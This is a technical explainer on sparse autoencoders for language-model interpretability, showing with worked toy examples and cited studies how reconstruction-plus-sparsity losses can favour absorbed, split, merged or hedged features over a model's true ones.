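# Objective mismatch in interpretability training losses, and methods that correct for it

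## Sparse autoencoders and the loss that trains them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that approximates the internal state of a larger one, usually a language model, as a weighted sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour by the computations inside it, use SAEs to look for the units a model works with, such as a direction for French text or legal language. Training adjusts the SAE to minimise a number called the loss. The standard loss is lower when the sum matches the original state more closely and uses fewer directions. Researchers want directions that the model itself represents and uses, and neither part of the loss measures this directly. Objective mismatch occurs when the solution with the lowest loss differs from the one users want, even with perfect optimisation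 and unlimited data.

### Activations, features and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and each token position, it computes a vector of numbers called the activation. In Pythia-70M, a small open model that much of the early work used, this vector has 512 entries.

Most neurons, the individual entries of an activation, don't stand for a single thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. So researchers look for directions in the activation space, which need not line up with any neuron. The linear representation hypothesis holds that an activation is roughly a sum of such directions, one per feature, each multiplied by the strength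 of that feature in the input. A feature is a property of the input that the model is presumed to represent. *On the Theoretical Foundation of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) gives a formal version in which the strengths are never negative, most of them are zero on any given input, and each corresponds to a concept a person could name.

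A space with 512 dimensions has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably needs many more features than that. Superposition is the storage of more features than there are dimensions, in directions that overlap. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through a picture small enough to check by hand. Draw three arrows of length one on a clock face, pointing to 3, 11 and 7 o'clock, so that 120 degrees separate each pair. These are three features in two dimensions:

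g₁ = (1, 0), g₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), g₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

If only the first feature is present, with strength 2, the activation is (2, 0). The features can be read back by taking the inner product of the activation with each arrow, which gives 2, −1 and −1. The two −1s are interference, which occurs because the other arrows point partly opposite to the first. Since strengths cannot be negative, a ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged) removes the interference and gives the correct strengths, 2, 0 and 0. But if all three features are present at equal strength, the arrows cancel and the activation is (0, 0), so no method can distinguish that input from one with no features.

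Superposition reduces error when features are rare. Shi and colleagues quantify this with two on/off features that share one dimension, where the first adds 1 and the second subtracts 1. Each is present independently with probability p. The ReLU readout fails only when both are present, which happens with probability p². It then misses both, so the expected squared error is 2p². A network that stored only the first feature would have an expected squared error of p. At p = 0.01, the error is 0.0002 with superposition and 0.01 without it.

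Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that trained networks can make this trade. They trained tiny networks to compress synthetic features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct them through a ReLU. When every feature was always present, the networks kept as many features as they had dimensions and dropped the rest. As the features became rarer, the networks stored more of them, first in opposite pairs and then in other arrangements. The evidence for large language models is less direct. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), treats both superposition and linear representation as unproven hypotheses. It cites concepts that models appear to represent nonlinearly, and work in which neurons respond to unrelated things even though the network has enough neurons to give each feature its own.

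### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

If activations really are sums of a few directions each, then one way to find the directions is to learn a list of them from which a few at a time suffice to rebuild any activation. An SAE does this in two steps:

z = σ(Wx + b) (encoder)

x̂ = Dz + c (decoder)

Here x is the activation and x̂ its reconstruction. The encoder multiplies x by a matrix W and adds a bias b to get one number, the pre-activation, for each latent (a unit of the SAE's hidden layer). The nonlinearity σ sets most of these numbers to zero, which gives the code z. The columns of D, called atoms, give one direction per latent and together form the dictionary. The decoder multiplies each atom by its latent's value, sums the results and adds a second bias c. Dictionaries usually have many more atoms than the activation has dimensions. Bricken and colleagues, for example, trained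 SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons.

The loss for one activation is

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·S(z)

and training lowers its average over millions or billions of activations. The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty S on codes that are not sparse, and the number λ sets how much reconstruction error a given amount of sparsity is worth. Two choices of S matter here. L0 is the number of nonzero entries in the code, and L1 is the sum of their absolute values, so the code (3, 0, 0.5) has an L0 of 2 and an L1 of 3.5.

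Without some pressure towards sparsity, many codes fit an activation equally well. The three arrows on the clock face add up to zero, so adding the same amount to all three latents doesn't change the reconstruction. For example, the codes (2, 1, 0), (3, 2, 1) and (12, 11, 10) all rebuild the same activation. In any dictionary with more atoms than dimensions, different codes can give the same reconstruction.

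### How ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU make a code sparse

L0, the number of nonzero latents, is what people mean by sparsity, but it is hard to train on. A small change to a latent's value almost never changes this count, so the gradient, which the training algorithm uses to adjust the weights, is zero. The first SAEs for language models used a ReLU nonlinearity and penalized L1 instead. L1's gradient pushes every positive latent down at the same rate, and those that contribute little to the reconstruction reach zero and stay there.

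*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) describes two side effects of the L1 penalty. First, L1 makes the values of latents that should be active too small, which is called shrinkage. Second, an SAE could reduce its L1 penalty to almost zero by scaling all its latents down and all its atoms up to match, without changing the number of active latents or the reconstruction. To prevent this, researchers usually fix the length of every atom at one.

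TopK drops the sparsity penalty. The encoder keeps the k largest pre-activations and sets the others to zero, so k fixes L0 in advance and the loss is only the squared error. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) used this method in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* to train an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations. They also needed countermeasures against dead latents, which permanently stop firing during training. Dead latents made up as much as 90% of the dictionary in some runs without countermeasures, and 7% in the largest SAE with them.

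JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold θ. Pre-activations above θ pass through unchanged, and those below it become zero. Suppose the pre-activations are 1.9, 0.3 and −1.2, and the 0.3 is interference. A ReLU lets the 0.3 through. Lowering the biases by 0.3 would remove it but also cut the 1.9 to 1.6. A threshold of 0.5 removes the 0.3 and leaves the 1.9 unchanged, as does TopK with k = 1.

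Rajamanoharan and colleagues train JumpReLU SAEs on L0 itself. This requires a special way to estimate the gradient, because a small change in a latent's threshold θ has no effect on almost every activation. The average loss over the whole dataset does change, because a few pre-activations are right at the threshold. Raising θ switches the latent off in those cases, which reduces the sparsity penalty by λ each time but removes the latent's contribution to the reconstruction. The method estimates the balance between these effects from examples whose pre-activations fall in a narrow window around θ, and adjusts θ until the reduction in penalty equals the increase in reconstruction error.

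On Google's Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations at least as closely as TopK SAEs with the same L0, but latents drawn at random from the two were about equally interpretable in human ratings and automated tests. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers now use the L1 version mainly as a baseline. Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma models, uses JumpReLU, and Llama Scope, a similar collection for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, uses TopK.

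### The loss worked out by hand

Take the three clock-face arrows as the dictionary, so that the atoms d₁, d₂ and d₃ match the true features exactly. The input contains the first feature at strength 2 and the second at strength 1. The activation is

x = 2·(1, 0) + 1·(−0.5, 0.87) = (1.5, 0.87)

The encoder uses the decoder's atoms as its weights and has no biases. The sparsity penalty is L1, with λ = 0.1. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023), one of the first papers to apply SAEs to language models, also tied the encoder to the decoder.

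The inner products of x with the three atoms give pre-activations of 1.5, 0 and −1.5. After the ReLU, the code is (1.5, 0, 0) and the reconstruction is (1.5, 0). The reconstruction differs from x by (0, 0.87), so the squared error is 0.75. The penalty is 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15, so the loss is 0.90.

This SAE has a perfect dictionary and still overlooks the second feature, because interference from the first cancels it exactly. Other codes for the same activation, with the same atoms, do better:

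| Code | Squared error | L0 | L1 | Loss with L1 | Loss with L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 0, 0), from the tied encoder | 0.75 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| (3, 2, 1), exact but wasteful | 0 | 3 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| (2, 1, 0), the true strengths | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| (1.9, 0.9, 0), the lowest loss with L1 | 0.01 | 2 | 2.8 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

The codes (2, 1, 0) and (3, 2, 1) have the same squared error, so only the penalty separates them. With an L1 penalty, though, the true code does not have the lowest loss. Reducing each active latent by 0.1 adds 0.01 to the error but subtracts 0.02 from the penalty, so the loss favors latents that are weaker than their true strengths. This effect is called shrinkage. With an L0 penalty, the true code has the lowest loss.

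### Where the hope comes from

The idea that sparse reconstruction might uncover the units a system really uses is older than language models. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field trained an algorithm to describe natural images with a code in which few units are active at once. The units it learned resembled cells in the first stage of the mammalian visual cortex, which respond to small, oriented patches of an image. Their follow-up, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), covered codes with more units than input dimensions, where the units necessarily overlap, as they do in superposition.

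Researchers studying superposition applied the method to neural networks. In Conjecture's interim research report *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022), Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge built artificial activations from known features and recovered those features using a one-layer autoencoder with an L1 penalty. Cunningham and colleagues then trained SAEs on Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. They had a language model describe each latent from examples, then use the description to predict the latent's value on new text. Their latents scored better on average than neurons or directions from older statistical methods, although the advantage shrank in later layers and nearly vanished in the last.

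Bricken and colleagues, working at the same time on a one-layer model, gave a reason to prefer such a simple encoder. Stronger algorithms for finding sparse codes exist, but they might find features that the model can't read from its own activations. An SAE's encoder is about as powerful as one of the model's own layers, so the model could plausibly find the same features the encoder does. Even if the model could use those features, it may not.

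### What the loss leaves out

Cunningham and colleagues treat each activation as a sparse sum of unknown true features g₁, g₂ and so on, and aim for a dictionary that contains an atom close to each one. The loss depends only on the activation, the SAE's own weights and λ. It includes neither the true features nor the model's later layers, so a direction that those layers ignore counts as much in the squared error as one of the same size that determines the next word.

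If the dictionary in the worked example had one more atom, pointing to 2 o'clock, straight along x, a single latent with value 1.73 would rebuild the activation perfectly. The loss would fall to 0.17 with L1 or 0.10 with L0, below anything in the table, even though the input contained no such feature. Gao and colleagues note that, in the extreme case, an SAE with unlimited atoms and one active latent per input could reconstruct everything perfectly by covering the space with atoms in every direction, but its dictionary would have no structure at all.

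Bricken and colleagues, who helped develop SAEs, wrote that their latents could in theory reflect patterns in the text alone, with no bearing on how the network functions, so they looked for evidence beyond the loss. One of their latents fires mostly on Arabic script. When they set it to zero, the model's predictions of Arabic characters got worse, and an SAE trained on a second model with a different random initialization had a closely matching latent. These results are good reasons to think the latent reflects more than patterns in the text, but neither comes from the loss, and they had picked this latent partly because it was easy to check. They also looked for a single metric of whether an SAE was working, like test loss in most of machine learning, but found none satisfactory.

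Quality scores computed after training do not necessarily show whether an SAE has found real features. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reported broadly similar SAE quality metrics for trained language models and for models with random weights, which have learned nothing. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a review of 138 studies, accordingly treats recovery of the underlying structure as a separate outcome from the reconstruction and sparsity that the loss measures. Olshausen and Field could compare their learned units with cells that physiologists had already recorded, but nobody has a comparable list of known features for a language model. This leaves open how far a low loss supports the belief that an SAE's directions are real features of the model and that the model uses them.

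## What makes a feature faithful, and what counts as a mismatch

A researcher who says that an SAE has found a real feature of a model may mean any of four things:

- The latent's atom points in the direction along which the model represents the feature.
- The latent is active on exactly the inputs that contain the feature.
- The model's later computation depends on the feature.
- People can understand what the latent responds to.

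Shi and colleagues make similar distinctions in a six-level scale of claims about features, with separate levels for reading off a feature's value, recovering its direction and showing that the model uses it. Evidence for one level does not establish the others.

### An example with cats and dogs

Suppose a model represents "animal" as the direction (1, 0) and "dog" as (0, 1), each with strength 1 when present. Every dog is an animal, so a dog produces the activation (1, 1) and a cat produces (1, 0). Two dictionaries reconstruct these activations exactly:

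| Input | Activation | Code with atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Code with atoms (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Cat | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Dog | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |

An ordinary ReLU encoder can produce the codes in the last column, with weights (1, −1) for the first latent and (0, 1.41) for the second. The first latent's atom is exactly the animal direction, but the latent does not fire on dogs. The second latent fires only on dogs, but its atom is 45 degrees away from the dog direction.

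Someone who looked at the inputs that activate the first latent would see cats, horses and birds and label it "animals". The label fits all of these examples, but it wrongly implies that the latent also fires on dogs. This is an example of absorption, where a general feature's latent fails to fire because a more specific latent has taken over its direction. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) reports absorption in language model SAEs, in latents that seemed to have a single clear meaning.

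A model may represent a feature without using it. Suppose the model's later layers read only the first coordinate, so they ignore whether an animal is a dog. Subtracting the true dog feature from (1, 1) leaves (1, 0), and the output doesn't change. But switching off the second dictionary's dog latent removes all of (1, 1), including the animal part, so the output does change. An experimenter could wrongly conclude that the model uses the dog feature.

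A latent's encoder and decoder directions can also differ. Here the animal latent detects along (1, −1) and writes along (1, 0). *Aligned Training* (2026) notes that practitioners use the encoder direction to detect a concept and the decoder direction to steer the model, and that it isn't obvious which is the feature's true direction. In a TopK SAE, an atom can have the right direction while its latent almost never fires, because other latents nearly always have larger pre-activations. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) points out that comparing atoms with true directions cannot reveal this failure. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on artificial activations with known features, therefore scores directions separately from how well latents classify inputs by whether they contain a feature. To score directions, it pairs each atom with a different true direction and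 averages the absolute cosine similarities.

### When the direction and the activation pattern go together

*Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* (2026) shows that neither kind of recovery implies the other in general. It models activations as sums of feature directions with positive strengths, then examines how much of the residual a candidate direction would capture above the sparsity threshold. The residual is the part of the activations that the dictionary has not yet explained. A direction can capture much of it without matching any single feature.

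The paper identifies special conditions under which the right direction and the right activation pattern coincide. One is that a single feature dominates each event that activates a latent. Another is that the directions form a regular simplex, an equally spaced arrangement such as the three clock-face arrows. With those arrows and a tied encoder, each latent fires exactly when its feature is present, as long as only one feature is present at a time. The earlier example had two features present, so it did not meet that condition.

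According to the paper, the loss itself can favour merged or split features when averaged over the whole distribution of activations, and the limits of a one-layer ReLU encoder are an additional source of error. Objective mismatch therefore needs a definition that doesn't depend on the encoder, so that the two causes can be told apart.

### A definition of objective mismatch

Let f be any rule that assigns a code to each activation, whether or not a small encoder could compute it. For a dictionary D and a rule f, define

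R(D, f) = average over all activations x of [ ‖x − D·f(x)‖² + λ·S(f(x)) ]

Let T be the set of pairs (D, f) that count as faithful in whichever sense the user has chosen. Objective mismatch occurs when

lowest R over all pairs < lowest R over the pairs in T

Because f can be any rule, a weak encoder cannot cause the inequality. Taking the lowest value rules out failed training as a cause, and averaging over all activations rules out a small sample.

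In the cat-and-dog example, let T contain only the true atoms with their true activation patterns. With λ = 0.1 and an L0 penalty, the loss on a dog is 0.2 under the true dictionary and 0.1 under the other one. With an L1 penalty, the losses are about 0.2 and 0.14. The two dictionaries have equal loss on every other input, so this is a mismatch under either penalty. A TopK SAE with k = 2 could reach zero loss with either dictionary, so the loss would not distinguish them, which would be a failure of identifiability.

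With artificial data, a researcher can test for mismatch by comparing the loss of the true features with that of a trained SAE. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) did this using 50 features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 11 features present in each input. They trained an SAE that could use only 5 latents per input on average. The trained SAE's latents mixed several features together, but its squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE with the true features and the same limit. A weak encoder cannot explain this result, because the true features were perpendicular, so a one-layer encoder could read each of them exactly.

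They also started a smaller SAE at the true features, with L0 set to 1.8, below the true average of 2. Training moved it away from them, which suggests that the true features were not even a local minimum of the training loss.

### The amortisation gap

Sparse coding, the older approach of Olshausen and Field, searches for the best code separately for each input. An SAE instead learns an encoder that produces the code in one quick calculation, an approach statisticians call amortised inference. For a fixed dictionary, the amortisation gap is the average loss with the encoder's codes minus the average loss with the best possible codes. For the activation in the clock-face example, with an L1 penalty, the gap was 0.90 − 0.29 = 0.61.

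*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) notes that the gap is zero only if the encoder is expressive enough and trained well enough. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that a standard encoder is not expressive enough to recover every sparse code when there are more features than dimensions.

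The clock-face arrows show why. Suppose that at most two of the three features are present at once. Each activation then has only one such code, so a search could find it. Let w₁ be the encoder's weights for the first latent. If features 1 and 2 are present with strengths a and b, the pre-activation is

a(w₁·g₁) + b(w₁·g₂)

This must equal a whatever the value of b, so w₁·g₂ is zero. By the same argument for feature 3, w₁·g₃ is zero too. But g₂ and g₃ point in different directions in a plane, and only the zero vector is perpendicular to both, so w₁ must be zero and the latent can't respond to feature 1. A bias doesn't help, because the equation must hold for every a and b. The general proof applies this reasoning to all pairs of features.

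This is a worst-case theorem, and O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't contradict earlier results in which simple encoders recover most codes from suitable distributions. They measured the gap on artificial data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, 3 of them active at a time. With the true dictionary fixed, an encoder with an extra hidden layer produced codes that correlated with the true ones nearly 10% better than the standard encoder's. Optimising each code separately improved the correlation further.

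They also trained SAEs on GPT-2 activations. The median latent from the larger encoder scored 0.83 in an automated interpretability test, compared with about 0.6 for the standard SAE. This is evidence against the idea that stronger encoders produce less understandable latents, but it doesn't address Bricken and colleagues' concern that the model might be unable to use the features those encoders find.

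If a researcher keeps the dictionary but replaces the encoder with a search for each input, and the codes become correct, then a weak encoder was causing the errors. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) ran this test on artificial data. With the true dictionary, the search recovered the codes almost perfectly in problems with up to 10,000 features. The search made little difference with dictionaries that SAEs had learned, because many of the atoms pointed in the wrong directions.

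The swap doesn't fully rule out the encoder as the cause, however, because an SAE learns its encoder and dictionary together, and a weak encoder might have led training to the bad dictionary. Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tested a classical algorithm that alternates between searching for codes and updating the dictionary. It uses squared error and an L1 penalty, like the original SAEs. On 100 features in 47 dimensions, its codes had a correlation of about 0.98 with the true ones, so a loss of this form was probably not the main obstacle in that case. With 5,000 features, the classical algorithm also failed to learn the dictionary.

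### Local minima and too little data

Training can also stop at a local minimum, where every small change increases the loss even though a better solution exists elsewhere. A clear sign of this is that the true features have a lower loss than the trained SAE, and training from a different starting point with the same data and loss finds them.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs that learned the 50 features correctly when L0 was 11 from the start or fell from 20 to 11 during training. When L0 rose from 2 to 11, many latents were still wrong at the end. The final loss was the same in all three cases, so the bad latents came from the path that training took. Tang and colleagues prove that, under stated conditions, the global minima of the loss correspond to correct recovery of the features. Where those conditions hold, bad features must have a cause other than objective mismatch.

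Poor recovery of the true features doesn't by itself show that the objective is mismatched. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that three kinds of SAE explained 67–73% of the variance in artificial activations but recovered almost none of the 3,200 features, although the dictionary size and target L0 were correct. A TopK SAE recovered nearly all of them in one setting, so the data were sufficient at least in that setting. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) describes SAEs that reached almost the lowest possible reconstruction error but matched fewer than 4% of the true features. Their codes were around ten times as dense as the true ones. In both cases, one would have to compare the SAE's full loss with that of the true features to tell a mismatch from failed training.

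If the problem is too little data, the learned features should change as the sample grows. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) proves that an SAE trained on a full dataset and one trained on a random fraction of it can converge to the same features. For this to hold, both must use the same objective, the samples must become large enough to represent the full distribution, training must approach the optimum, and that optimum must be identifiable.

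They then compared SAEs trained on smaller samples of Gemma 2 2B activations with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had cosine similarities above 0.7 with those of the same reference latent. For one type of SAE, the percentage of shared latents rose from 2.2% with 5 million activations to 16.9% with 25 million and 28.9% with 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference SAE's at 25 million.

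More data therefore made a large difference to the individual features, but the reference SAE's features cannot be assumed to be the true ones. If the loss favours the wrong features, more data will bring an SAE closer to those wrong features. In the experiment by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, the classical algorithm needed about 1,000 samples to recover the features, while SAEs failed even with more, so a lack of data could not explain their failure.

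### Do true features exist?

Tests against a known dictionary assume that such a dictionary exists. For instance, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect the activation at the word "Canada" to be a sum of directions for concepts such as "country", "North America" and "noun".

Even if activations are linear combinations of features, the activations alone don't determine which features. Barin-Pacela and colleagues show this with a line of algebra. If A is the dictionary and z the code, then for any invertible matrix M,

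Az = (AM)(M⁻¹z)

so the dictionary AM with the code M⁻¹z produces the same activations. Some further principle has to select one dictionary, and the usual choice is sparsity. But in the cat-and-dog example, the sparser dictionary is the one that combines "dog" and "animal" in a single atom. Someone who defines features by sparsity would call that dictionary the true one.

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) questions whether one kind of SAE could find every concept. ReLU and JumpReLU latents fire on one side of a flat boundary, so they suit concepts that such a boundary can separate. TopK latents separate concepts by angle, but a fixed k assumes that every concept needs the same number of dimensions. Some concepts don't fit that assumption. For example, earlier work found the days of the week arranged in a circle, which takes two dimensions. In the paper's experiments,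 different SAEs recovered different concepts. Hindupur and colleagues still think that concepts have a real structure for an SAE to match, but that structure need not be one direction per concept.

A weaker standard is that separate training runs should learn the same features. SAEs meet this standard only partly. Paulo and Belrose, cited by Ghosh and colleagues, found that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points learned substantially different features. Gerasimov and colleagues, also cited by Ghosh and colleagues, found that the unstable features contribute little to reconstruction and lie in small subspaces that do recur between runs. This suggests that SAEs from different runs often learn the same subspace but divide it into different directions.

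If a unique true dictionary exists, disagreement between runs shows that at least one of them missed it. Agreement is weaker evidence, since runs that minimise the same loss can reach the same wrong answer. In the cat-and-dog example, every run that reached the lowest loss would learn the combined atom.

Another standard is whether the model behaves the same when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation. This requires no list of true features, and it may be enough for someone who wants a compact substitute for the activation. However, meeting this standard is little evidence that individual latents are faithful. In Ghosh and colleagues' experiments, SAEs trained on 50 million activations preserved the model's next-word predictions almost as well as the reference did, yet fewer than half of their latents met the strict matching test.

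The definition of objective mismatch works with any of these standards, because only the set T changes. If T contains every SAE that preserves the model's output, the dictionary with the combined dog-and-animal atom does not count as a mismatch, since it reconstructs every activation exactly.

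## How reconstruction and sparsity can favour the wrong features

In the cat-and-dog example, the dictionary that combined "dog" with "animal" had a lower loss on dogs and the same loss on everything else. How much this lowers the average loss depends on how often dogs occur. Let f₁ = (1, 0) be a general feature such as "animal", and let f₂ = (0, 1) be a specific one such as "dog", which never occurs without f₁. Suppose 30% of inputs contain f₁ alone, 10% contain both, and 60% contain neither.

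### Absorption with numbers

With atoms f₁ and f₂, one latent fires on 30% of inputs and both fire on another 10%, so the average L0 is 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5. Every active latent has value 1, so the average L1 is also 0.5. If the combined atom (f₁ + f₂)/√2 replaces f₂, a single latent with value 1.41 represents a dog.

| Atoms | Squared error | Average L0 | Average L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ and f₂ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
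| f₁ and (f₁ + f₂)/√2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.44 |

The true dictionary has the higher loss for any positive λ, by 0.1λ with an L0 penalty and 0.06λ with L1. No dictionary that reconstructs these activations exactly can have a lower loss than the absorbed one, because every nonzero activation needs at least one active latent. If all atoms have length one, the latent values must also add up to at least the length of the activation, which is 1 for f₁ and 1.41 for the pair.

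In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin and colleagues prove that partial absorption also lowers the L1 penalty. In their proof, the specific latent's atom absorbs a share δ of the general feature and becomes f₂ + δf₁, so the general latent fires at only 1 − δ when both features are present. Reconstruction is exact for every δ from 0 to 1, and L1 falls steadily as δ rises. The proof lets the atom grow longer as it absorbs more, but L1 still falls steadily if the atom's length is fixed at one. L0 doesn't change until δ reaches 1 and the general latent switches off.

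They also trained SAEs on four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. The SAE recovered all four when the features occurred independently. When the second feature occurred only with the first, the SAE learned the absorbed solution for that pair and still recovered the other two.

Real features probably don't have fixed strengths or perfect hierarchies, so variants of the toy model relaxed these assumptions. In one variant, the general feature's strength varied somewhat. Its latent then fired at 0.22 instead of 1 when both features were at full strength, and not at all when the general feature was at 0.75. In another, the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time, and the general latent fired at 0.67 when both were present. Absorption can therefore reduce a latent's activation without eliminating it, and can occur without a strict hierarchy.

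### Absorption in language models

Looking for absorption in a real model requires a general feature whose presence is easy to check. Chanin and colleagues used the first letter of a word. They prompted Gemma 2 2B for the first letter of a token, and trained a linear probe (a simple classifier on the model's activations) to find the direction for each letter.

One Gemma Scope SAE has a latent that seems to mean "starts with S". It fires on most such tokens but not on "short", although a probe for the first letter classifies that token correctly and the model can spell it. A latent for the word "short" fires instead. Its atom has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of the "starts with S" latent's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of that direction. Switching off the "short" latent had by far the largest effect on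 the model's answer. Removing the probe's direction from its atom eliminated this effect, so the "short" latent was carrying the information about the first letter.

Their absorption rate generalises this test. It is the share of tokens correctly classified by the probe on which no latent for the letter fires and another latent, partly aligned with the probe, dominates the effect on the answer. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and the rate rose with wider dictionaries and lower L0. The metric probably undercounts, because it misses cases where the main latent fires weakly or several latents share the absorbed direction. It also stops working after layer 17, because the model has by then moved the letter information to another token.

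### Splitting and merging

Feature splitting removes the general latent entirely, whereas absorption keeps it but stops it firing on some inputs where it should. Suppose every punctuation mark is a comma, a full stop or a question mark, and the model represents each as "punctuation" plus a direction of its own. The true dictionary has four latents and uses two per mark. A dictionary with three latents, each the sum of "punctuation" and one specific direction, is just as accurate and is sparser, because it uses only one per mark.

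Chanin and colleagues don't think splitting is necessarily harmful. In one SAE, "starts with L" had split into one latent for capitals and another for lower case, and both were easy to find and understand. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) are more worried, because the model might use the general concept that is missing from the dictionary.

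Unrelated features can also merge, which Bussmann and colleagues call feature composition. If "red" and "triangle" each occur on 20% of inputs, independently, then both occur on 4%. Separate latents for the two features give an average L0 of 0.40. Adding a third latent for "red triangle", which fires in place of the other two, lowers it to 0.36. Composition needs this spare latent because "red" and "triangle" still need their own latents for inputs where only one of them occurs. Absorption doesn't need one, since "dog" never occurs without "animal". This may be why the SAE with four latents recovered four independent features but not the hierarchical pair.

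A strong sparsity penalty can have the opposite effect and replace several specific features with one general direction. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculate when this pays. They give each specific feature the direction v + αrᵢ, where v is the direction shared by the whole family and rᵢ is a perpendicular direction of its own. If k of these features are present, separate latents reconstruct them exactly at a cost of λk. A single latent for v costs only λ but leaves a squared error of α²k. The single latent is therefore cheaper when

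λ > α²k / (k − 1)

With α = 0.5 and three features present, the threshold is 0.375. Zhang and colleagues call this absorption too, although here the general direction replaces the specific ones.

On artificial data, trained TopK SAEs switched within one step of the predicted sparsity budget in 12 of 16 settings. The evidence from a language model is less direct. Zhang and colleagues compared how closely atoms in SAEs for Pythia-160M matched the general and specific directions of word families such as "fruit". On held-out families, the differences followed the order the formula predicts, with rank correlations of −0.61 and −0.91 in two layers. But those were TopK SAEs, which have no λ, so the result can't show that any of them had crossed the threshold.

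### Hedging when the SAE has too few latents

All but the last of the distortions so far reduce the sparsity penalty without adding error. Squared error alone can favour the wrong features if the SAE has fewer latents than there are features. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) analyses this in an SAE with a single latent.

With the animal-and-dog frequencies, a lone latent for f₁ reconstructs 90% of inputs exactly and misses the dog part on the other 10%, for an average squared error of 0.1. Now tilt the latent's direction by an angle θ towards f₂, in both the encoder and the decoder. The error becomes

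0.3 sin²θ + 0.1(1 − sin 2θ)

The first term is the new error on animals that aren't dogs, and the second is the reduced error on dogs. The sum is lowest, at 0.07, when the tilt is about 17 degrees. The latent fires on the same 40% of inputs as before, so an L0 penalty doesn't discourage the tilt. Mixing in part of a feature that has no latent of its own, as this latent does, is called feature hedging.

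Hedging can also occur without a hierarchy. When two features were positively correlated, the single latent picked up some of the second feature under a weak L1 penalty, but a strong penalty prevented this. When the features were negatively correlated, the latent picked up a negative amount of the second feature, and a stronger penalty didn't prevent it. When the features were independent, the latent was correct, but the decoder's bias picked up the second feature's average strength.

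A wider dictionary reduces hedging because more features get their own latents, but it increases absorption.

To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. If the old latents had been hedging, their atoms should lose some of the directions that the new latents cover. The hedging score is how much the old atoms change along the new atoms, minus how much they change along random directions. In SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with between 128 and 65,536 latents, the score was much higher at 4,096 latents and below, but it never reached zero. In one case, a single added latent learned to fire on references to CSS style sheets in HTML. The old latent that changed most along the new direction was one for the "rel" attribute, which web pages use when they link to style sheets.

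The score shows that an atom's direction depends partly on which other latents the SAE has room for, which would not happen if each atom had converged to a true feature. The score does not establish that the new latents are true features.

### "Sparse but Wrong"

An SAE with a latent for every feature can still have a similar problem if too few latents are allowed to fire at once. In the animal-and-dog example, a TopK SAE with k = 1 has an average error of 0.1 with the true atoms and zero with the absorbed ones. *Sparse but Wrong* shows the same problem on a larger scale in an experiment with 50 features, where the trained SAE had a lower squared error than the true features.

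In the paper's smaller experiment, where training moved an SAE away from the true features, the SAE mixed features that were correlated. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions, each present on 40% of inputs, so that two were present on average. The first feature had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the others, and the others were uncorrelated with each other. They trained BatchTopK SAEs, a variant of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents over a batch instead of the number for each input. With L0 set to 2, the SAE learned all five features. With L0 at 1.8, the latents for the other four features each picked up some of the first feature, but none of each other's. When the correlations were negative, these latents picked up a negative amount of the first feature.

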